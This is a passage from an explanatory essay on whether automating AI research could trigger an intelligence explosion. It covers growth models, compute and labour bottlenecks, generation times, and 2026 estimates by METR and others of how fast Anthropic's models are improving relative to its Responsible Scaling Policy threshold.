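- If the limit rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. If 10,000 agents got little further than 1,000, the extra agents would mostly be duplicating work. Better coordination tools might change the result, so researchers would have to repeat the test as those tools improved.

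### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Some models of automated research still reach a mathematical singularity quickly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. Its simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

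In the standard equation, any growth that stays faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the equation's fixed exponent. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to A log A, the percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. The doubling times then shrink roughly in the proportions 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … Their sum has no upper limit, so A stays finite at every date.

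Growth could keep accelerating without reaching a singularity if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord admits that this is a narrow possibility, because duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily slow growth further. Still, it shows that observers can't identify a singularity from accelerating growth alone. For example, an AI's measured ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern without ever becoming infinite.

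An r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but it is not conclusive. Ord points out that a singularity depends on the whole future relationship between ability and the rate of improvement, and researchers can measure only a small part of that relationship.

### The time for one round

The standard equation also assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, a company has to design a better system, train or modify it, and put it to work before it can help with the next round. Ord calls this delay the generation time, by analogy with the time between generations in a growing population.

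If a round always takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 rounds in a year. Each round makes a finite improvement, so the AI's ability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are. A singularity is therefore impossible unless the time per round shrinks towards zero.

A shrinking doubling time isn't enough for automated research to speed itself up, because each round of research could still take just as long. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first makes AI twice as good, the second four times as good and the third 16 times as good. The average doubling time falls from three months to six weeks and then to about three weeks. If the pattern continued, it would keep falling towards zero, but there would still be only four rounds a year.

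The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. In a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers run on the computers they improve. They take two years to double computing speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doublings instead took 1 year, then ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, their total time would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

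The improvement in each round can shrink, as long as the improvements add up to an unlimited total. By Ord's theorem, a singularity requires both this unlimited total and infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so even enormous improvements can't produce one if the rounds stay too long.

A company could shorten a round by training its next model faster. In an example from Eth and Davidson, a company that made training 30 times as efficient could finish in a third of the time and still train with ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden include this trade-off in another variant of their simulation. In a typical explosion, the pace of software progress would double after every six doublings of software instead of every five, because one doubling would go toward shortening training. The probabilities hardly change, but the variant assumes that the company can keep cutting training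 time as progress speeds up.

A company could also improve its AI without training a new model. It might change the model's instructions, give it better tools or train it briefly on a particular skill. Some of these changes take seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

Training a new model takes longer partly because many of its calculations depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell notes that more chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a single experiment whose steps must run in order. Improving chips can take even longer, and Ord says developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking method could take decades. Each of these times might fall a lot, but probably not to zero.

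Ord therefore expects an explosion to have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, while humans do the research. It becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens the rounds, then exponential again, but much faster than at first, once the rounds can't get any shorter. It finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

The third phase could still be extremely fast. If each round makes AI 50% better and takes six months, AI becomes 2.25 times as good in a year. If the rounds shorten to a month and stay that length, it becomes about 130 times as good in a year. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. The reports would help show how much faster progress could still get.

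## Bottlenecks in compute, human work and data

The growth equation that forecasters usually apply to AI software has one input, research labour. Critics of the software-driven explosion think AI research has other bottlenecks, just as a restaurant with one oven can't serve a hundred times as many meals by hiring a hundred times as many cooks. Millions of automated researchers might have to wait for chips to test their ideas, for people to do the work AI can't, for good training data, or for a training run to finish.

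### How far labour can replace compute

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. The usual choice here is one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

research output = [α × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If a company trying to keep its costs down responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2; if it uses 0.5% more, σ is 0.5.

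When σ is below 1, a scarce input caps output no matter how plentiful the other input is. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no cap, but extra labour adds less and less output. When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly well.

In an example with equal weights, both inputs start at 1, and labour then grows 1,000-fold while compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are −1 and output is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 1,000), or just under 2. If σ is 1, output is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

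| σ | Research output with 2 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 270 | No limit |

The column for doubled labour shows why σ is so hard to measure. A company that doubled its research staff would get 33% more research if σ were 0.5 and 41% more if σ were 1, and nobody measures research output precisely enough to tell the two apart. With 1,000 times the labour, the two values of σ give results that differ by a factor of 16.

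### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research from how companies responded to prices. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they asked how much more compute per employee the companies used as a result.

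They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. In a second version, where the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

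A hypothetical example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Compute looks like an excellent replacement for labour, with a σ of 2. But suppose the company's largest models also take 100 times as much compute to train. A near-frontier experiment now costs 10 times as much relative to wages, and the company runs as many per researcher as before. It hasn't replaced any experiments with labour despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

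Neither version is clearly right. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the answer. The second depends heavily on an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which partly produces the finding that companies didn't adjust that number in response to prices.

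Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with nine times as much compute going to experiments as to final training runs. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ if it is equally wrong every year, but outsiders can't check that. The estimate of σ also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

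If σ is above 1, automated research speeds itself up whenever the returns to research, r, are above 1. If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, Whitfill and Wu show that a lasting explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. That seems unlikely, because if they did, a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without AI.

### Dividing the returns by three

Fixed compute weakens the feedback loop even if σ is exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the effect from spending shares, because in a competitive market an input's share of spending should roughly match how strongly output depends on it. They guess that compute takes 59–75% of AI companies' research spending, or about two-thirds. With compute fixed, research output would then grow with the cube root of labour, so doubling labour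 would give only 26% more research.

The estimated returns to research therefore have to be divided by three. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, based on counts of published papers, were about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision. Dividing by three gives about 0.6 and 0.4, which are too low for research to keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson only halved their estimate to allow for fixed compute, which left a range with 1 in the middle.

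Ho and Whitfill don't treat this as a refutation. Counting papers on language misses ideas that came from computer vision, and counting OpenAI's staff misses the academics whose work OpenAI uses. Since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, including it would raise the estimated returns. They are also wary of the growth equation, because economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, while forecasters are applying it to inputs that might grow a thousandfold.

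They would rather see experiments. A company could randomly give research teams different compute budgets and compare their discoveries. Compute wouldn't be much of a bottleneck if teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, but it would be a serious one if their discoveries fell by nearly nine-tenths.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies AI labour instead of human labour, and an even cheaper survey that asks managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Estimating σ from the survey would be hard. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling one of them would speed up progress by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if σ is 1, and managers' answers would have to be precise enough to tell these apart. Varying AI labour is more promising because a company can multiply it a hundredfold.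 With equal weights, that would double research output if σ is 0.5 and raise it tenfold if σ is 1.

### Smaller experiments and better ones

Some sceptics take their estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, from other industries. Epoch AI used a figure of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and equal weights on the two inputs, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such figures are weak evidence about AI research.

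One of Davidson's reasons is that economists typically estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. No one has tested the formula over that range. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory gets more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And they tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. Reorganising an industry takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast AIs might reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

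Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so software progress relieves its own bottleneck. One objection is that companies learn most from experiments near the size of their largest models, and efficiency doesn't provide more of those, because the largest models keep improving too. Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that training runs outgrew the supply of chips for a decade, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments by the end of it, yet algorithms don't seem to have improved more slowly as a result.

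That second answer is good evidence that such experiments aren't strictly necessary, but it doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, and the time horizon grows more slowly if compute does. The past decade fits their model and Davidson's view about equally well. A few years of sharply slower compute growth would distinguish between the two, since compute is a bottleneck if algorithmic progress slows too.

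Choosing experiments better is the other way to save compute, and AI agents weren't good at it in early 2026. *MLS-Bench* (2026) let five agents decide how to spend a limited amount of compute on experiments of different sizes, and they generally did worse than when they had less freedom. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes moving OpenAI's Codex agent to more powerful chips, after which an automated reviewer's average score for its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The agent lacked good experimental designs rather than chips. Agents like these were therefore unlikely to make up for scarce compute, but better judgment could still improve results a lot on the same hardware.

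*TasteVal* (2026) isolates this kind of judgment. One AI chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes all the code. Together they are allowed 40 hours on a single advanced chip. If newer models keep getting better results from the same 40 hours, judgment is replacing compute. If the results level off while models keep improving at other tasks, compute is probably the bottleneck.

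Davidson's strongest reason for rejecting the manufacturing figures is that their implications seem wrong to him. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of less than 10, since they could find many ways to use less compute, such as stopping bad experiments early and optimising every piece of code. He also doubts that the maximum speed-up is below a factor of 30. He therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, but this estimate rests on intuition about a situation nobody has seen.

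If he is right, limited compute would hardly slow research at first. With 1,000 times the labour, research would run 10 times as fast at the bottom of his range and 32 times as fast at the top. With 100,000 times the labour, it would run about 20 times as fast at the bottom and 316 times at the top, so limited compute would affect the later stages more. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

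### Work that only people can do

Extra AI labour also has limited use if some research tasks still need people. In Tadepalli's model of efficiency and capability, research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another.

Suppose AI gets stuck at 80% of the tasks. If tasks couldn't replace each other at all, the company's researchers could put all their time into the remaining fifth and get through five times as much research as they would without AI, but no more. Some substitution raises this ceiling. If s is the share of tasks only humans can do, the ceiling is:

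maximum research = human labour ÷ s^(1/(1−σ))

At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the ceiling is about 62 times what the humans would achieve alone, even with unlimited copies of the AI. It rises only when AI learns to do more of the tasks, and each halving of the share left to humans raises it about sixfold.

An explosion therefore has to meet two conditions. Let η (eta) be the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology improves by 1%, and μ (mu) the percentage by which the human-only share falls. As in the growth equation, λ reflects duplicated effort and β reflects ideas getting harder to find. The conditions are:

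- **Efficiency:** λη > β
- **Capability:** λμ > (1−σ)β

Better technology has to increase the supply of AI labour fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and shrink the human-only share fast enough for that labour to be useful. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and σ is 0.6, a 1% improvement in technology must raise efficiency by more than 0.83% and cut the human-only share by more than 0.33%.

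Since nobody has a complete list of research tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate the share that only humans can do. The model assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. Based on the lengths of 96 METR tasks, each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work, with a plausible range of 30% to 73%. On these figures, human work is less likely than efficiency to be the bottleneck. It is the sole obstacle to an explosion in 7% of the simulations, compared with 37% for efficiency.

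That result depends on the assumption that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. A research director might spend one afternoon deciding which of three projects to cancel, and AI could remain bad at that decision long after it can complete month-long software projects. The model may also be too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts an AI that chooses experiments better than any human only as more efficient at that task, and so omits an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

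Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI automates each one. Human work would be the bottleneck if the part AI can't do stopped shrinking over several generations of models while AI kept getting cheaper at everything else. Anthropic has published only totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain.

Automation can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training a model through two necessary processes, each using half the computation. If AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total computation only roughly halves. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Growth could therefore speed up in a way that looks like the start of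 an explosion, then slow down again.

### Data

Data could run short for some abilities and not others. AI can create its own practice problems in programming, where a computer can check the answers, but less easily in business planning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at finding algorithms but more slowly at most economically valuable work. In that case, a superhuman AI researcher might arrive well before AI that matches top experts in every field, contrary to forecasts that put the two milestones close together.

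Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress makes the available data go further, so a shortage would ease as algorithms improved. But some apparent algorithmic progress may have come from better data. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most of it did, and want controlled experiments to find out. Researchers could train models with old algorithms on new data, and with new algorithms on old data. Data would look like a bottleneck if the new data produced most of the gains and AI-generated data couldn't produce similar gains.

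### Waiting for results

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for each new model to train, which is part of what Ord calls the generation time. Training time is the bottleneck if tested improvements go unused until the next training run, and if extra chips allow larger models but don't shorten training.

Individual experiments cause the same problem on a smaller scale. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), agents that wait for each result can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day on tasks that need a lot of compute. Adding a thousand researchers wouldn't help if they all had to wait for the same result before deciding what to try next.

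## Whether the acceleration has begun

In the autumn of 2026, researchers made two serious attempts to measure whether AI was already speeding up its own development. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop was still too weak to keep progress accelerating. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The results seem to conflict, even though Cunningham works at METR, which also helped fund the September paper.

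### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop with three links. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The loop's strength is the product of the three elasticities. If the product is 0.6, a 1% increase in research effort eventually leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the effect dies away. If the product is above 1, each increase leads to a larger one, and progress keeps accelerating even without more human researchers or chips.

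Two of the links have rough estimates, with ability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Link | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to algorithms | Doubling effort doubles efficiency | Both have roughly tripled each year |
| Algorithms to ability | Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points | Past effect of doubling training compute |
| Ability to research effort | Unknown | Almost no direct evidence |

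Doubling research effort therefore adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15%. (This is 1 ÷ 6.5 in the paper's logarithmic units, or closer to 17% when compounded point by point.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

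To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported an uplift of about 4x, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required an uplift of about 12x over the same 16 points.

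The average gain per point is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported uplift is very likely an overestimate, and the uplift applies only to people's work, which is one part of research effort. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, a fourfold uplift in labour only doubles research effort, and each point adds about 4%. But the later points probably added more than the earlier ones, which an average over all 16 hides. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, just as the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

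The threshold is uncertain too. The assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year comes from a 2024 study of the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. The September result is a reasonable first estimate, but one plausible change to an input would reverse it.

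### What Anthropic reports about its own research

The fourfold uplift comes from a staff poll, and such polls are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic has published other internal figures that depend less on how fast people feel they work. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

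Anthropic also gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Gains like these can run out abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

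The best evidence about research judgment comes from 129 real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see the outcome of the session, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement between models is more informative than the win rates themselves, since every model faced the same moments. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the win rates don't show that Claude has better judgment than they do.

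In a longer test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

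Most of this evidence concerns tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, so it fits the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues consider possible. They say that broad capabilities, those that matter to the wider economy, would also accelerate only if the benefit they get from each improvement in algorithms does not shrink too quickly. If every doubling of efficiency helped AI write training code but helped it less and less with legal work, research could keep accelerating while legal work improved at an ordinary pace. This split might not last, because a narrow system could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

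### Naam's larger gap

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Naam (2026) used Cunningham and colleagues' model but was more sceptical. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the September paper's figures, it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

The size of the gap depends mostly on how much AI has helped researchers. Suppose the uplift over those 16 index points was 2 instead of 4, and labour is half of research effort. Then effort rose by about 41%, or about 2% per point, and the loop would have to be seven times stronger. An uplift of 2 isn't unreasonable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, although not all of them worked at leading AI companies.

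Naam also argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, and that AI companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace. On this view, some of the help from better AI only makes up for ideas getting harder to find, which is a good reason not to treat every rise in uplift as a future acceleration. But his claim that the data showed no sign of runaway acceleration was the part of his case most vulnerable to new evidence. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and called for better data, some of which METR published less than six weeks later.

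### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study its internal records and interview its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models themselves.

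The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
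| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row makes the result look more certain than it is. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from changing assumptions about how the difficulty of test problems varies, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Brinsa also says that the METR team wasn't unanimous about the overall judgment.

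METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now. Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on AI's share. For now, the acceleration comes mainly from AI helping people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

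Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason, but outsiders would need the same data to estimate the strength of the loop. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

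The study covered "well-specified tasks", and METR is unsure how far the result extends to real work. The result could therefore reflect an acceleration only in narrow capabilities.

### From double the progress to ten times the work

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to explain a doubling. Allowing for some uncertainty, a roughly 4- to 9-fold speedup would have been enough at the start. This assumes that training compute is still growing at its old rate, that algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress, and that labour and compute for experiments matter equally.

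Cotra estimates that the uplift must by now be about 10. This assumes that researchers are using up the easy improvements faster than before while the company hires at roughly the old rate, so keeping the new pace requires more and more help from AI.

An uplift of 10 is usually a bigger gain than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher does ten days of work for every day that passes outside.

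The answer depends heavily on the doubling. The table applies the assumptions about the start of the acceleration to other figures from METR's range. It doesn't account for uncertainty or for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall acceleration caused by AI | Uplift in labour needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 4 to 6 |
| 2 | 6 to 9 |
| 2.9 | 15 to 23 |

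The 1.7 figure is METR's main estimate adjusted on the assumption that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which the AI Futures Project also assumed when it revised its dates in November. The result also depends on weighting labour and compute equally. If compute counts for two-thirds of research and labour for one-third, the uplift is the cube of the speedup in algorithms, and doubling overall progress requires an uplift of 16 to 27. But if compute for experiments has also been growing faster than before, labour accounts for less of the acceleration.

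Cotra notes that about 10 is close to what the staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, they put their uplift from the best internal model at about 12 on average. They answered by choosing an emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but hearing that the company is moving twice as fast may also make staff feel more productive.

### The threshold in Anthropic's policy

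Anthropic has made one version of this acceleration a formal milestone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of its own models, defines a threshold of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if two things are true:

- The company observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
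- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Unlike most milestones that forecasters use, which have no official standing and trigger nothing in particular, this one is part of a safety policy. Whether AI has reached it therefore affects how the company is supposed to treat its own models. Anthropic has also raised the milestone with investors, saying in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

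Cotra thinks the acceleration has already begun. METR's estimate is about 2, and "plausible" is an easy standard to meet for a cause that METR considers responsible for most of the acceleration. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

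According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but still below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but said a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

A threshold of exactly 2 is hard to apply when reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The baseline is also ambiguous. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had a slow stretch during that period, which METR considers possible, recent progress could be twice the average rate but less than twice the fastest. The safest reading is that Anthropic is at the threshold, as far as anyone can measure.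 Since the policy also covers acceleration that the company expects, waiting for a more exact figure would be hard to justify.

### How both findings could be true

The September and November findings are about different things. Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether progress would keep accelerating without new staff or chips, while METR measured how fast progress is at a company that keeps adding both.

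A loop well below the threshold can still double the pace of progress. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop's strength is about 0.56 if the fourfold uplift counts in full. Each unit of progress from new staff and chips then leads to another 0.56 of a unit through better AI, which leads to 0.32, then 0.18, and so on. The total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If the loop's strength stayed the same, progress would speed up to about 2.3 times its pace without AI's help and then stop accelerating.

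| Estimate | Strength of the loop | Pace at which progress settles |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's gap of 5 to 10 times | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Fourfold uplift, with labour as half of research effort | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Fourfold uplift, counted in full | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| At or above the threshold | 1 or more | It never settles |

If progress at Anthropic has settled at twice its old pace, the strength of the loop is about 0.5. Even a 2.9-fold acceleration would imply only 0.66. METR's result is therefore compatible with the September calibration, but it is hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate unless the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range or AI caused little of it. But the result can't show that the pace has settled. If AI became much more useful only in the past few months, the pace is still rising and the loop could already be stronger than 0.5.

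In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. He also argues that extra labour has sped up progress without running into a severe shortage of compute, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. For example, with equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could only double the pace of research, and on Cotra's assumptions algorithms are already improving faster than that. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and Davidson changed his mind only slightly about how much extra labour speeds up progress. He also thinks research effort may improve AI somewhat more than he had assumed, especially if AI's help doesn't explain all of the acceleration.

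Davidson concludes that the report is strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. AI could take over research quickly because it is already good at it and improving fast. Even then, the feedback loop of AI improving AI could be too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

### A single rise or a compounding one

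METR's graph might also show a one-off improvement. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These learn through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough at the time. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

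Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The late-arrival explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 when it included all developers, and its view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It explains the following year less convincingly, because METR had seen evidence about causes that outsiders haven't and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

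Trends in the leading model can also be misleading because the lead can pass from one company to another. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's own growth had sped up. Similarly, the best score in the industry can start rising faster because a company that was already improving quickly has taken the lead. METR's main analysis avoids this problem by following only Anthropic.

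A third possibility is that Anthropic's scores jumped when it moved to Mythos, a larger class of model than Opus. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was about 1.6 times the earlier one. METR's newest data make a jump alone unlikely, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration fits well. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. That would be more worrying than a constant pace of twice the old one since October 2025, because the pace would still be rising.

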